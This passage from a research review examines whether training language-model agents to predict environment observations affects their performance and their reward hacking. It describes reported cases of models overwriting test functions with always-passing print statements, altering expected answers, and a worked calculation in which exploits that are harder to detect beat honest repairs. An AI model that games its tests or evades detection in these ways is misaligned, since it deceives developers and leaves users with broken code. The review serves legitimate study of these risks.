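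| PaW | The next observation, for the 75% of actions with the highest uncertainty | A bounded loss on tokens with a probability of 0.2 or less | Weight between 1 and 0, lower when the group's average reward is higher | Household tasks, shopping, web search |
| EnvRL | The next observation, and the action between two observations | Cross-entropy on each token | Weight starts at 0.1 or 0.2 and falls to 0 | Household tasks, shopping, web search |
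| TAPO | The next observation | Cross-entropy on each token | A separate update after every fourth reinforcement learning update | Household tasks, shopping |
| RWML | A description of the next observation | A reward for similarity to the real one | A separate stage before reinforcement learning on tasks | Household tasks, customer service, a small terminal test |

The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent might have to find a knife and put it on a side table. The shopping tasks come from WebShop, a simulated online store. PaW, EnvRL and TAPO all improved on plain GRPO in both environments. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gains ranged from 3.6 to 7.9 points on ALFWorld and from 8.0 to 10.2 points on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model they were mostly smaller, from 2.5 to 7.6 points across the two environments.

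These results are not fully independent. The papers on EnvRL and TAPO report identical results for plain GRPO, down to the standard deviations, so the figures probably come from a shared earlier source. If so, at least one group compared its new runs with another group's earlier runs, and small differences in set-up could account for part of the gains.

### Text that nobody could predict

Some output is unpredictable even for a model that understands its environment perfectly. A terminal may print the current time or the random name of a temporary file, and WebShop's pages contain arbitrary product codes. Such tokens have a large effect on the cross-entropy loss. In the example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the least likely token accounts for about three quarters of the total loss.

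PaW replaces the negative logarithm of the probability with one minus the probability, so the three losses become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This keeps an unlikely token from dominating, because its influence on the weights no longer grows as its probability shrinks. PaW also ignores any token with a probability above 0.2, on the grounds that the model has learned it well enough. Only the third token remains, so the loss for the whole output is 0.9 divided by three, or 0.3.

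When Lu and colleagues put ordinary cross-entropy back, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse than with GRPO alone, scoring 68.5% instead of 70.0% on ALFWorld and 57.2% instead of 60.6% on WebShop. This seems to conflict with ECHO, which uses ordinary cross-entropy and improved on GRPO.

Different weights are a likely explanation. To get its weight, PaW divides the group's average reward by the highest possible reward and subtracts the result from one. If a quarter of the attempts at a task succeed, the weight is 0.75, which is 15 times ECHO's. The papers scale their losses differently, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but EnvRL's results also suggest that the weight matters. With cross-entropy, the small model scored 77.4% on ALFWorld at a starting weight of 0.2 and 72.3% at 0.4, compared with 72.8% for plain GRPO. Cross-entropy appears to help when its weight is small, and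 the main benefit of PaW's loss may be that it can be given a larger weight without hurting performance.

PaW helped most where reinforcement learning had very little reward to learn from. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO alone on WebShop rarely earned any reward and ended with a success rate of 4.0%. Adding PaW raised that to 62.2%. The prediction loss kept updating the model while nearly every attempt failed, and eventually the model succeeded often enough for GRPO to improve it further. This is one model in one environment, but the result fits the argument that failed rollouts contain useful information.

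The same process could affect reward hacking. An agent that never passes the tests is never rewarded for exploiting them. If prediction training gets it to pass sometimes, GRPO will reinforce whatever produced those passes, including any exploits.

### Working out the action from its result

EnvRL also trains the model on inverse dynamics, where it sees two consecutive observations and identifies the action that came between them. Wang and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to focus on the parts of an observation that its actions can change and to ignore the rest. The task needs its own prompt, so each update requires an extra forward pass. This pass took 1.6 seconds, while rollouts took more than 150 seconds per training step.

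Wang and colleagues also trained the small model with each objective alone.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| GRPO with state prediction | 73.5 | 64.5 |
| GRPO with inverse dynamics | 71.9 | 66.0 |
| GRPO with both | 77.4 | 67.0 |

On WebShop, inverse dynamics alone produced nearly all of the improvement, even though the model never practised predicting what would happen next. This makes it hard to attribute the WebShop gains to forecasting in particular. Practice at relating actions to their results, in either direction, seems to be enough. On ALFWorld, neither objective did much by itself, and only the combination clearly helped. The standard deviations are about four points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

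Inverse dynamics would be hard to use for detecting exploits from test reports alone. In the leap-year task, repairing the code and changing the expected answer produce the same report on the visible tests, so the model could tell them apart only if its observations also included the edited files.

### When to train on predictions

EnvRL's weight starts high and falls to zero along a cosine curve, reaching half its starting value halfway through training. This is meant to help the model learn how the environment works early on and concentrate on the reward later. When Wang and colleagues kept the weight constant, the small model's score on WebShop dropped from 67.0% to 62.8%.

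Throughout training, TAPO follows every fourth ordinary reinforcement learning update with a separate update that trains the model only to predict the next observation. On WebShop, this raised the small model's success rate from 56.8% to 66.2%. The success rate was 63.6% with a prediction update after every second reinforcement learning update, and 59.6% with one after every twentieth.

Li and colleagues also tried stopping the prediction updates early. Stopping after 40 steps gave 61.8% and stopping after 20 gave 59.1%, so they conclude that prediction is useful throughout training, not only as a warm-up. However, stopping after 20 steps leaves only five prediction updates, so the lower score could come from having fewer updates rather than from having them early. A fair test of timing would give each model the same number of prediction updates and change only when they happen. Without such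 a test, the results from EnvRL and TAPO don't necessarily contradict each other, since both show that too much or too little prediction training is worse than a moderate amount.

Prediction training may also weaken some of the model's other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model's accuracy was 59.1% before training, 57.9% after GRPO and 56.5% after TAPO. These drops are small, but a model trained with an extra objective can differ from its comparison model in more than its ability to predict.

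### Rewarding the meaning of a prediction

RWML trains the model on prediction as a separate task. The model first attempts each training task several times, and the researchers split these rollouts into single steps. For each step, the model receives the history and the action, reasons about what will happen, and describes the next observation. An embedding model then converts the description and the real observation into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. If the two lists are close enough, the prediction gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. GRPO trains the model on these rewards just as it would on test results.

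In one example from ALFWorld, the agent is about to walk to a countertop to look for a knife. The model predicts that it will find a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork there. The countertop holds butter knives, a fork, a spoon, wine bottles, sponges and several other things, but no bowl. A similarity reward can give the model credit for getting the general idea right, whereas cross-entropy would penalise it for failing to predict the exact words and item numbers.

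Yu and colleagues compared RWML with training on the same data using an ordinary token loss. On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 13.0% of tasks before either kind of training, 32.6% after RWML and 2.8% after training with the token loss. They then trained the models on the tasks themselves with reinforcement learning. The RWML model reached 87.9%, while the token-loss model reached 80.4%, about the same as a model with no prediction stage (81.0%).

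The token loss's poor result doesn't mean that ECHO's approach is wrong, because Yu and colleagues used the loss at full strength, in a separate stage, and without letting the model reason before it predicted. ECHO adds a small amount of the same loss while the agent is learning to act. The comparison with RWML also changes both whether the model reasons first and how its predictions are scored, so RWML's advantage could come from either.

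Two checks support the claim that RWML teaches prediction. A model trained on the same data but rewarded only for well-formed answers improved very little, from 13.0% to 15.1%. When people judged the ALFWorld predictions without knowing which model wrote them, the share with all the information needed for the task rose from 11% to 67%. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring the predictions with another language model, but found this easier to exploit than the embedding comparison.

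It is less clear that similarity of meaning suits code. The reports "3 passed" and "2 passed, 1 failed" are similar texts, but for a code agent the difference between them matters most. Yu and colleagues had a related problem in a customer service benchmark, where tools return structured data and the embedding model could fail to detect a missing or incorrect field. For those replies they measured the overlap in wording instead, which worked better.

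The RWML paper includes only a small experiment on terminal tasks. Because terminal output can be long, the experiment kept only the first 50 and last 50 tokens of any output over 128 tokens. After RWML training, Qwen3-8B's success rate on TerminalBench-2.0 rose from 3.1% to 5.6%, and the share of its tool calls that caused errors fell from 41.8% to 31.6%. The same model reached a similar success rate, 5.17%, with ECHO, but the two experiments used different agent harnesses and training tasks, and RWML used no task rewards.

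## Do the gains come from predicting the environment correctly?

The RWML and ECHO papers, and others on similar methods, attribute their gains to better knowledge of the environment. Any argument that prediction training will change an agent's conduct also depends on the assumption that agents use what they have learned to predict. But this training also updates the model hundreds of times and gives it practice at reasoning about its situation. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one can't separate these effects.

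*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained some models on wrong answers to try to separate the effect of predicting correctly from other possible causes of the gains.

### The same training with wrong targets

In RWML's prediction stage, a model earns a reward when its prediction is close enough to a target. Che and colleagues repeated this stage with Qwen2.5-7B in three versions that differ only in the reward:

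- **True targets:** the target is the observation that followed the action.
- **Mismatched targets:** the target is a real observation from a different step in the training data.
- **Coin flips:** there is no target, and each prediction earns 1 or 0 at random.

The gap between the untrained model and the one trained on true targets is the total effect of the training. Comparing true with mismatched targets isolates the effect of learning what an action leads to, because the model learns what text from the environment looks like in both cases. Coin-flip rewards contain no information about the environment, so any gain that remains with them must come from something else in the training.

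The table shows results on ALFWorld, the household simulation, as percentages. Pass@64 is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts. Another language model measured prediction accuracy by judging predictions for 1,200 new steps, ignoring details nobody could know in advance, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Pass@1, actions listed | Pass@64, actions listed | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list |
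|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| True targets | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

When the prompt listed the available actions, mismatched targets gave about nine tenths of the pass@1 improvement that correct targets gave, even though they left the model much worse at prediction than before training. Coin flips gave about three quarters. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on correct targets, and their advantage on a single attempt disappeared over 64 attempts.

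Che and colleagues also tested a distillation method, in which a frozen copy of the model is given the next observation in advance and the model in training learns to match the copy's token probabilities. With actions listed, pass@1 was 29.3% with true observations and 26.7% with mismatched ones. The pattern therefore isn't specific to GRPO.

In another control, they computed the usual scores but shuffled them among the eight predictions for the same input. Shuffling lowered Pass@1 from 37.3% to 28.4% with true targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% with mismatched ones. A reward that depends on the prediction therefore helps, even when the target is wrong. Prediction accuracy doesn't explain the benefit, since shuffling the mismatched scores raised accuracy from 27.3% to 49.6% but made the agent worse at its tasks.

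It is unclear why coin flips help, since on average they favour no answer over any other. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which uninformative rewards improved scores on reasoning tasks. Their GRPO runs also included a small bonus for varied output, which might encourage an agent to try more actions, but they didn't test the bonus separately.

These results conflict with the control in which Yu and colleagues rewarded a model only for well-formed answers. That model barely improved, and they concluded that RWML's gains come from prediction. The results probably differ because their control stopped training the model early on. Once every answer in a group is well formed, the rewards are all equal and give GRPO no learning signal, whereas coin flips keep producing unequal rewards. If so, the format control removed most of the updates along with the prediction. EnvRL's ablations have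 a similar limitation, because Wang and colleagues removed whole objectives and never replaced the correct targets with wrong ones.

### When the agent has to write its own actions

A code agent doesn't get a list of valid actions, so the runs without one are closer to its situation. In these runs, true targets did worst of the three rewards, with a pass@1 of 9.0%, compared with more than 14% for the other two. They solved 52.9% of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 74.1% for coin flips. The agent trained on true targets also failed to carry out an action on 65.3% of its steps, compared with 49.6% for mismatched targets, so learning what follows a valid action evidently didn't teach it to write one.

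The evidence is not enough to conclude that correct targets are harmful. With the distillation method, true and mismatched observations gave almost the same pass@1 without a list (4.8% and 4.9%), and true observations did better over 64 attempts. The paper's confidence intervals also come from resampling tasks, so they don't measure variation across repeated training runs.

ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, supplies no list of actions. Training with true targets raised prediction accuracy there from 36.7% to 71.7%, but the agent succeeded in only 1.7% of its attempts (pass@1). Mismatched targets cut prediction accuracy to 10.1%, yet pass@1 was still 1.1%. Over 64 attempts, coin flips again did best, with 16.0% of tasks solved, and true targets did worst of the three, with 11.5%. That difference is nine of the 200 test tasks, and success was so rare that the results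 are better evidence of a gap between prediction and action than of which reward is best.

### What changed in the agents' behaviour

All three rewards made the ALFWorld agents less repetitive. When actions were listed, the untrained model spent 24.7% of its steps repeating a cycle of observations and actions. After training, this fell to between 1.9% and 3.3%, and was lowest with the coin-flip reward. Failed actions fell from 63.3% of steps to between 14% and 20%. The trained agents also more often proposed an action and then decided against it, although human reviewers confirmed only 40 of the 60 cases they checked.

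In one episode, an agent trained on mismatched targets has to heat an apple it is holding. At an open microwave, it predicts that heating the apple there won't work because the apple isn't inside. It considers the stove but tries the microwave anyway. The apple heats up, and the agent goes on to finish the task. It succeeded because it didn't act on its wrong prediction.

Che and colleagues looked for the same separation at 710 fixed points in ALFWorld episodes. They compared the probability each model gave to the real next observation with the probability it gave to a wrong one. This ratio was roughly 10,000 times higher for the model trained on true targets than for the model trained on mismatched targets. Yet the two models chose similar actions after reasoning.

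### A similar test of the token loss

The audit doesn't cover ECHO's token loss. The closest test is in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher unconnected with EnvRL. Wang trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld with GRPO and added a token loss on a short description of the next observation, covering the agent's location, whether it can see any objects, and the state of the nearest container. He then replaced the descriptions with increasingly meaningless text. The table gives success rates on 140 games for runs with the same random seed.

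| Added to GRPO | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.9 |
| A second pass over the same data, with no prediction | 48.6 |
| Correct descriptions | 68.6 |
| Correct descriptions, assigned to the wrong steps | 81.4 |
| Random strings in the format of a description | 87.1 |
| Random words with no format | 67.9 |

The extra loss helped a lot, but correct descriptions did no better than nonsense. With a second seed, correct descriptions gave 57.9% and shuffled ones 67.9%. Wang concludes that the extra update acts as a regularizer, which steadies the training, and that what the model learns about the environment contributes nothing measurable.

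With an 8-billion-parameter model, the content of the descriptions made a difference, but not reliably. Two of three runs with correct descriptions collapsed to a success rate of zero, while the third reached 85.0%, the study's best result with correct descriptions. A single run with shuffled descriptions reached 79.3%. On WebShop, the simulated store, correct descriptions improved results by 3 points with one seed and worsened them by 14 with another.

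Most of Wang's conditions had a single run, all the models came from one family, and each run used a quarter of the usual training budget. ECHO also differs from his method because it trains on the terminal's full output at half the nominal weight. Still, Shrivastava and colleagues compared ECHO only with GRPO alone, so the same explanation could apply to their results. Training ECHO on output from unrelated commands would test that explanation, but nobody appears to have done this.

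*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) also suggests that informative targets matter. It trained small recurrent networks, not language models, on tasks with a measurable hidden state. In one task, the digits of a binary number appear one at a time, the agent chooses about half of them, and it earns a reward if the finished number is divisible by five. An extra symbol at each step can reveal the current remainder. Adding a loss for predicting this symbol didn't help the network learn the remainder when the symbol was pure noise. When the symbol was informative one time in ten, the same loss raised reward from 0.61 to 0.80 of the best possible on episodes much longer than those in training. The gain was only from 0.90 to 0.93 on episodes of familiar length, so tests on familiar tasks could miss some of the benefit of correct prediction.

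### Is the next observation the right target?

Another possible reason for the weak link between prediction and success is that these methods teach facts the agent doesn't need. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* that the next observation contains whatever the environment reveals, which may not be what the agent needs for its decision.

Suppose an agent holding a cup stands at a closed microwave and heats the cup. The next observation is only that the agent has heated it. The useful facts are that heating works with the door closed and that the agent is still holding the cup, so it can go straight to the cabinet where the cup belongs. The agent with the apple lacked this kind of knowledge.

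Cai and colleagues build what they call agent-authored targets in three steps. The model first writes three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could affect its next action. A search then finds relevant records of what happened after earlier actions. Finally, a larger language model uses these records to correct the beliefs and answer the questions in a short paragraph. The agent's model learns to produce that paragraph from the situation alone.

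The comparison method trains the model on the same records to predict the next observation. Every model then learns from 32 demonstrations and trains with GRPO. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training before the demonstrations | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 59.4 | 84.6 | 70.6 |
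| Next observations | 76.8 | 67.2 | 86.7 | 73.2 |
| Agent-authored targets | 83.1 | 73.4 | 90.1 | 76.6 |

The difference was much larger without the demonstrations. On ALFWorld, the small model reached 71.6% with GRPO alone, 70.6% after agent-authored training and 13.2% after next-observation training. So learning to predict observations in a separate stage can badly damage an agent's ability to act, as Yu and colleagues also found with an ordinary token loss. Agent-authored targets avoided this damage. They didn't improve on GRPO alone on ALFWorld, but they raised success on WebShop from 58.6% to 63.8%.

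Cai and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations. Their agent-authored targets did better even with the same number of training tokens. Before GRPO, the small model succeeded on 24.7% of ALFWorld tasks after training on these targets, and on 14.8% after training on a larger model's general reasoning. Part of the advantage may still come from the larger model that writes the target paragraphs. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own paragraphs, it led next-observation training on ALFWorld by 2.7 points, which is within the variation between runs.

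Cai and colleagues didn't try giving the model paragraphs written for other situations. Their results show that agent-authored text is a better target than raw observations, but without that control, they don't show that the text works because it is true. In a small sample, human reviewers judged that the records supported only 70% of the claims in the paragraphs.

### From text games to terminals

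ALFWorld and ScienceWorld have simple rules and short replies, and an agent can often recover from a wrong guess by trying something else. A code agent works with long output and many interacting files, so accurate predictions could help it more. The strongest evidence for this is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which examined a model's reasoning on TerminalBench-2.0. Training on environment prediction raised the accuracy of the model's explicit predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. The trained model also used these predictions to reject approaches that wouldn't work and to revise its plans before running any command.

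Foresight is supposed to help in that way, but a sensible command after a written prediction doesn't show that the prediction caused the choice, as the microwave episode illustrates. The comparison is also with the model before this training, not with one trained on wrong targets.

Agents may not use accurate forecasts even when they have them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents that could consult a separate world model rarely did so, and almost none performed better with access to it. Forecasts can help when the procedure forces the agent to use them. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent playing the board game Diplomacy had to choose the move with the best predicted outcome. This helped mainly when the predicting model knew the other players' moves.

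None of these experiments measured exploitation, but they weaken arguments about it that treat a higher success rate after prediction training as proof that the agent foresees the results of its actions or takes them into account. If the agent mainly tries more alternatives and repeats itself less, its rate of exploitation could change for reasons unrelated to foresight.

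## Why might better prediction reduce exploitation, and why might it increase it?

If a code agent learned to predict the results of its commands and acted on those predictions, it would be better at finding both repairs and exploits. There is no direct comparison, so the case for exploitation going down or up rests on arguments and on experiments with related methods.

The view that better prediction increases exploitation is easier to find in print than the opposite view. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, writes that agents with world models are more capable of reward hacking "precisely because they can simulate the consequences of their own actions". His experiments measure how a deliberate disturbance of a world model's input carries over into its later predictions, so they don't test this claim.

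Others say that greater ability in general can also increase exploitation. In a blog post, DeepMind (2020) warned that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate, unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes more capable agents as better at finding flaws in their rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews proposals by some theorists to limit how strongly an agent can optimize a flawed objective.

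*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of reward hacking. It used four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. This happened with five of the nine flawed rewards, so greater capability doesn't make every proxy fail. The study also didn't vary the agents' prediction skill separately.

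*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent can perform better, or achieve more complex goals, only by learning a more accurate model of its environment. Evidence about more capable agents may therefore partly be evidence about agents that predict better. The link between capability and prediction may be weak in practice, since GRPO alone raised pass rates in the ECHO experiments but barely improved the model's predictions of terminal output.

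No published work appears to argue that training a code agent to predict execution or terminal output will make it cheat less, and the nearest statements are about other designs. *The Agentic Surge* (Toback, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has called the push for agents based on language models a "recipe for disaster" because such models have no world model. In lecture slides, LeCun (2026) proposes agents that predict the consequences of possible actions and search for actions that accomplish the task, subject to safety guardrails. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposes systems that seek understanding and have no goals of their own, and would use them to monitor agents. Neither proposal relies on accurate prediction alone, since LeCun's agents also need guardrails and Bengio keeps the predictor separate from the agent that acts.

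### The choice as expected reward

Suppose an agent can try an honest repair, which passes the grader with probability $p_H$, or an exploit, which passes with probability $p_E$. Passing earns a reward of 1. With probability $q$, someone detects the exploit, whether or not it passed, and the agent loses $c$. The expected rewards are

$$V_H = p_H, \qquad V_E = p_E - qc.$$

An agent that maximizes proxy reward will choose the exploit whenever $V_E$ is greater than $V_H$. The numbers below are invented.

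| Situation | Honest repair | Exploit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before prediction training, no detection | 0.3 | 0.2 | Honest repair |
| After prediction training, no detection | 0.5 | 0.6 | Exploit |
| After, with a 0.5 chance of detection and a penalty of 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | Honest repair |
| After, with an exploit that is harder to detect (0.05) | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 | Exploit |

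Prediction training made this agent a better programmer, but it also made cheating the better choice. Honest success rose by 0.2 and exploit success by 0.4, so the exploit overtook the honest repair, which had led by 0.1. If exploit success had risen only to 0.3, the honest repair would have stayed ahead.

With a penalty of 1, any chance of detection above 0.1 makes the honest repair preferable again, if the agent takes that chance into account. An agent that doesn't foresee detection still values the exploit at 0.6, so it cheats and receives 0.1 on average. But foresight can also help an agent find an exploit that is less likely to be detected, as in the last row.

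A policy trained with GRPO doesn't have to do this calculation. Over many rollouts, training pushes it towards the action with the higher expected reward, as long as the policy tries both. Predicting results matters most for actions the policy has rarely or never tried.

### Which exploits would a better forecast favour?

Suppose the agent in the leap-year task could predict the grader's result. If the grader used clean tests, the agent would abandon hard-coding and changing the expected answer, but it might still copy the maintainers' published fix. If the grader reused the agent's edited test file, the agent would lean towards changing the expected answer. Accurate prediction leads an agent away from exploits that fail and towards those that work, so its effect depends partly on how well the developers have protected the grader.

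ECHO trains the agent to predict the terminal's replies, not the grader's result. Since the visible tests produce the same output after tampering as after a real repair, an agent that relied only on these predictions would have no reason to prefer the repair. The agent can learn about the hidden tests only through the reward.

### If honest work succeeds more often

Better prediction might reduce exploitation by making an agent a better programmer, with less need to cheat. The closest test of this argument is *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), although its experiments involve no prediction training. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion), on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The reward was 0.5 for a program that compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function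 that ran the tests, though the prompt did not suggest this.

Both models tried rewriting the tests from the first training step, but mostly failed because their own programs couldn't pass the new checks. After about 10 steps they switched to trying to solve the problems legitimately, but the problems were too hard and they received little reward. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that always succeed. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for both models.

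Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to rewriting the tests. Llama-3.2, which solved fewer of them, did return to it. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. Both models returned to cheating sooner when the limit was lower.

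This supports the argument, but it doesn't show that better coding models generally cheat less. Without access to the tests, training brought Phi-4-mini to a pass rate of 15.2% on LeetCode's test problems and Llama-3.2 to 6.8%. With access, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 99.9% of cases and Llama-3.2 in 78.9%. Cheating seems to depend on how an agent's ability compares with the difficulty of its tasks. On tasks as hard as those in TerminalBench-2.0, where ECHO's agents still mostly failed, agents would rarely earn reward honestly even after prediction training.

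The expected rewards explain why Phi-4-mini cheated on the harder problems. At a pass rate of 15.2%, honest attempts earn an average of about 0.46 from the tests, while a rewrite that always passes earns 3. On the easier problems, the same rewrite would still have earned at least as much as a correct solution, but the model stayed honest, probably because it never discovered the rewrite that works. As long as honest solutions earned rewards, GRPO made rewriting rarer, so the model had fewer chances to come across the print statements.

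If that explanation is right, honest success protects an agent partly by keeping it from experimenting with exploits. Prediction training could weaken this protection, because an agent that can foresee what an untried rewrite would do doesn't need to discover it by accident. It would also know in advance that its first rewrites would fail. Wu and Tang suggest that honest work taught the models more about what passes, and so made their later cheating more effective. They didn't test this directly, but it would be a small-scale example of better prediction increasing exploitation.

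### Dense targets beside a flawed reward

Prediction may also reduce exploitation by giving the model something to learn from besides the reward. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding only a checkable final answer, regardless of how the model reached it, encourages guesses and fabricated reasoning. Terminal output supplies a target for every token, and a weak grader doesn't make those targets wrong.

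*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, argues that dense rewards can keep a model's intermediate steps in line with the final objective. Those rewards score the steps themselves, whereas a prediction loss trains the model to predict what follows a command, whether or not running it was a good idea. If an agent passes by altering the grader's settings, ECHO therefore reinforces that edit just as plain GRPO does.

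The argument is stronger where prediction replaces some of the training on rewards, as in ECHO's runs without a grader. A developer might also use prediction training to reach the same skill with fewer reinforcement learning steps, so the policy would have less time to find the grader's weaknesses. Neither approach helps much if the developer then trains the model for a long time with the same flawed grader. Any comparison would therefore have to account for the amount of training on rewards.

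### Foreseeing detection and damage

An agent may also avoid an exploit if it foresees getting caught or causing harm. Wu and Tang tested a penalty for getting caught. During training, they had another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, judge whether each attempt appeared to exploit the evaluator, and they penalized the attempts it flagged. On test problems where the models could still overwrite the tests, the penalty reduced Phi-4-mini's cheating rate from 99.9% to 31.6% and Llama-3.2's from 78.9% to 23.6%.

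Penalizing detected exploits can change what a policy learns to do. But these models didn't have to predict anything, because the penalty applied to attempts they had already made. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent would avoid an exploit because it predicts a penalty it has never received. It also doesn't show whether the judge tended to miss the exploits that remained.

Unlike detection, damage may not affect the reward at all. An agent might correctly foresee that changing the expected answer for 1900 will leave users with a faulty leap-year function. Foreseeing this makes no difference in the formula above, because harm to users doesn't reduce $V_E$. The forecast matters only if the agent gives some weight to whether the function works. If its score were 1 for a working function and 0 for a faulty one, the exploit in the table would score 0 even if it always passed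 the tests. Better prediction would then make it easier for the agent to recognize the honest repair as the right choice.

### Judging a forecast by current values

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses forecasts in this way. Its method, MCVL, checks some of an agent's new experiences before the agent learns from them, and scores the forecast by the agent's current values rather than the reward it has just received.

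The agent first trains on data that contains no reward hacking. From this data it learns a reward model, which estimates the reward for each action, and a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. It then enters an environment where hacking is possible. When a reward differs from the reward model's estimate by more than a set amount, MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. Each resulting policy then acts in a simulation for $n$ steps, and the original agent's estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison, give it a score:

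$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n, a_n).$$

Here $R_\psi$ is the reward model's estimate of the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $Q_\theta$ is the value function's estimate of the reward from step $n$ onwards, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MCVL averages this score over several simulated runs. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other copy.

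In one test environment, the agent earns +1 for moving a box up and −1 for moving it down. A faulty cell also gives +5 each time the agent steps on it. An ordinary agent learns the policy that collects the most +5 rewards, which moves the box down. An agent using MCVL predicts that learning from the +5 would lead it to move the box down. Its existing reward model gives that behavior a low score, so the agent discards the experience. In another version of the environment, collecting the +5 doesn't interfere with moving the box up. There the agent keeps every experience and learns the best policy, so MCVL doesn't reject rewards merely because they are surprising.

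Opryshko and colleagues ran MCVL in four such grid worlds and on three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. MCVL's final performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary agents exploited the flaws. They also prove that if the frozen estimates are within $\epsilon$ of the true value for both copies, the comparison between them can be off by at most $2\epsilon$, so MCVL rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\epsilon$.

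The forecast has to extend far enough ahead. The researchers' comparison of the agent before and after a single training step didn't reliably prevent hacking. The agent's behaviour changed only once its own estimates had begun to favour the hack, so by then those estimates also favoured the change.

Much of the protection comes from the old values, though, rather than the forecast. An agent that kept its original reward model frozen and did no forecasting matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Forecasting made a clear difference in a task where the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell and a supervisor is present only half the time. The agent with the frozen reward model performed very badly there, while MCVL did as well as the agent trained on the true reward. MCVL also offers no protection if the original estimates already assign high value to exploiting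 the flaw. This could happen if the designers rewarded a boat for collecting boosts and it circles to collect them instead of finishing the race.

The tomato-watering task most resembles the situation of a code agent. The proxy reward depends on how the tomatoes look, and stepping on a bucket makes them all look watered. MCVL avoided this hack only when its simulation tracked the tomatoes' real condition. Similarly, a tampered test file can make the terminal show passing tests for broken code, so even an agent with good values could be misled if it judged its plans only by the predicted output.

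MCVL differs greatly from language model training. Its networks had two hidden layers of 128 or 256 units and learned from stored single steps, which the method could filter one at a time. GRPO learns from whole rollouts and has no value function to score a forecast. In the grid worlds, each check involved training both copies for between 500 and 7,500 updates, which would take far too much compute with billions of parameters. It would also be difficult to find language model training data that is certain to contain no hacking. Finally, MCVL forecasts how an update will change the agent's own policy, and training on execution traces or terminal output doesn't teach a model to predict that.

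## Can the prediction objective or a learned simulator be exploited?

The exploits described so far rely on gaps between the tests and the real task, but prediction training creates other gaps. An agent can make its environment easier to predict by choosing actions with obvious results, and a model rewarded for good predictions can learn what a judge tends to accept. When developers replace the terminal or the tests with a learned model, an agent can also learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

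### Rollouts that are easy to predict

An agent in a terminal partly chooses what it will have to predict. It has to predict which checks fail if it runs the leap-year tests, but only the word "done" if it runs `echo done`. Neuroscientists call a version of this the dark-room problem, in which a creature that only tried to avoid surprises could stay in a dark room.

ECHO's sweep of loss weights shows what happens when prediction counts for too much.

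| Weight of the prediction loss | What Shrivastava and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.005 | Too weak to help reliably; the prediction loss could even rise |
| 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 | The useful range |
| 0.1 | The agent stopped improving at its tasks or got worse |
| 0.2 | Runs could collapse into rollouts with predictable but useless output |

Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the collapse to competition between the GRPO and prediction losses. Strong prediction updates might damage the agent's ability to write useful commands until every attempt at a task fails. GRPO would then provide no signal, and the prediction loss would provide little because the output has become easy to predict, so the agent would be stuck. The collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the agent learned to seek out predictable results, because ECHO's prediction loss doesn't reward choosing predictable commands.

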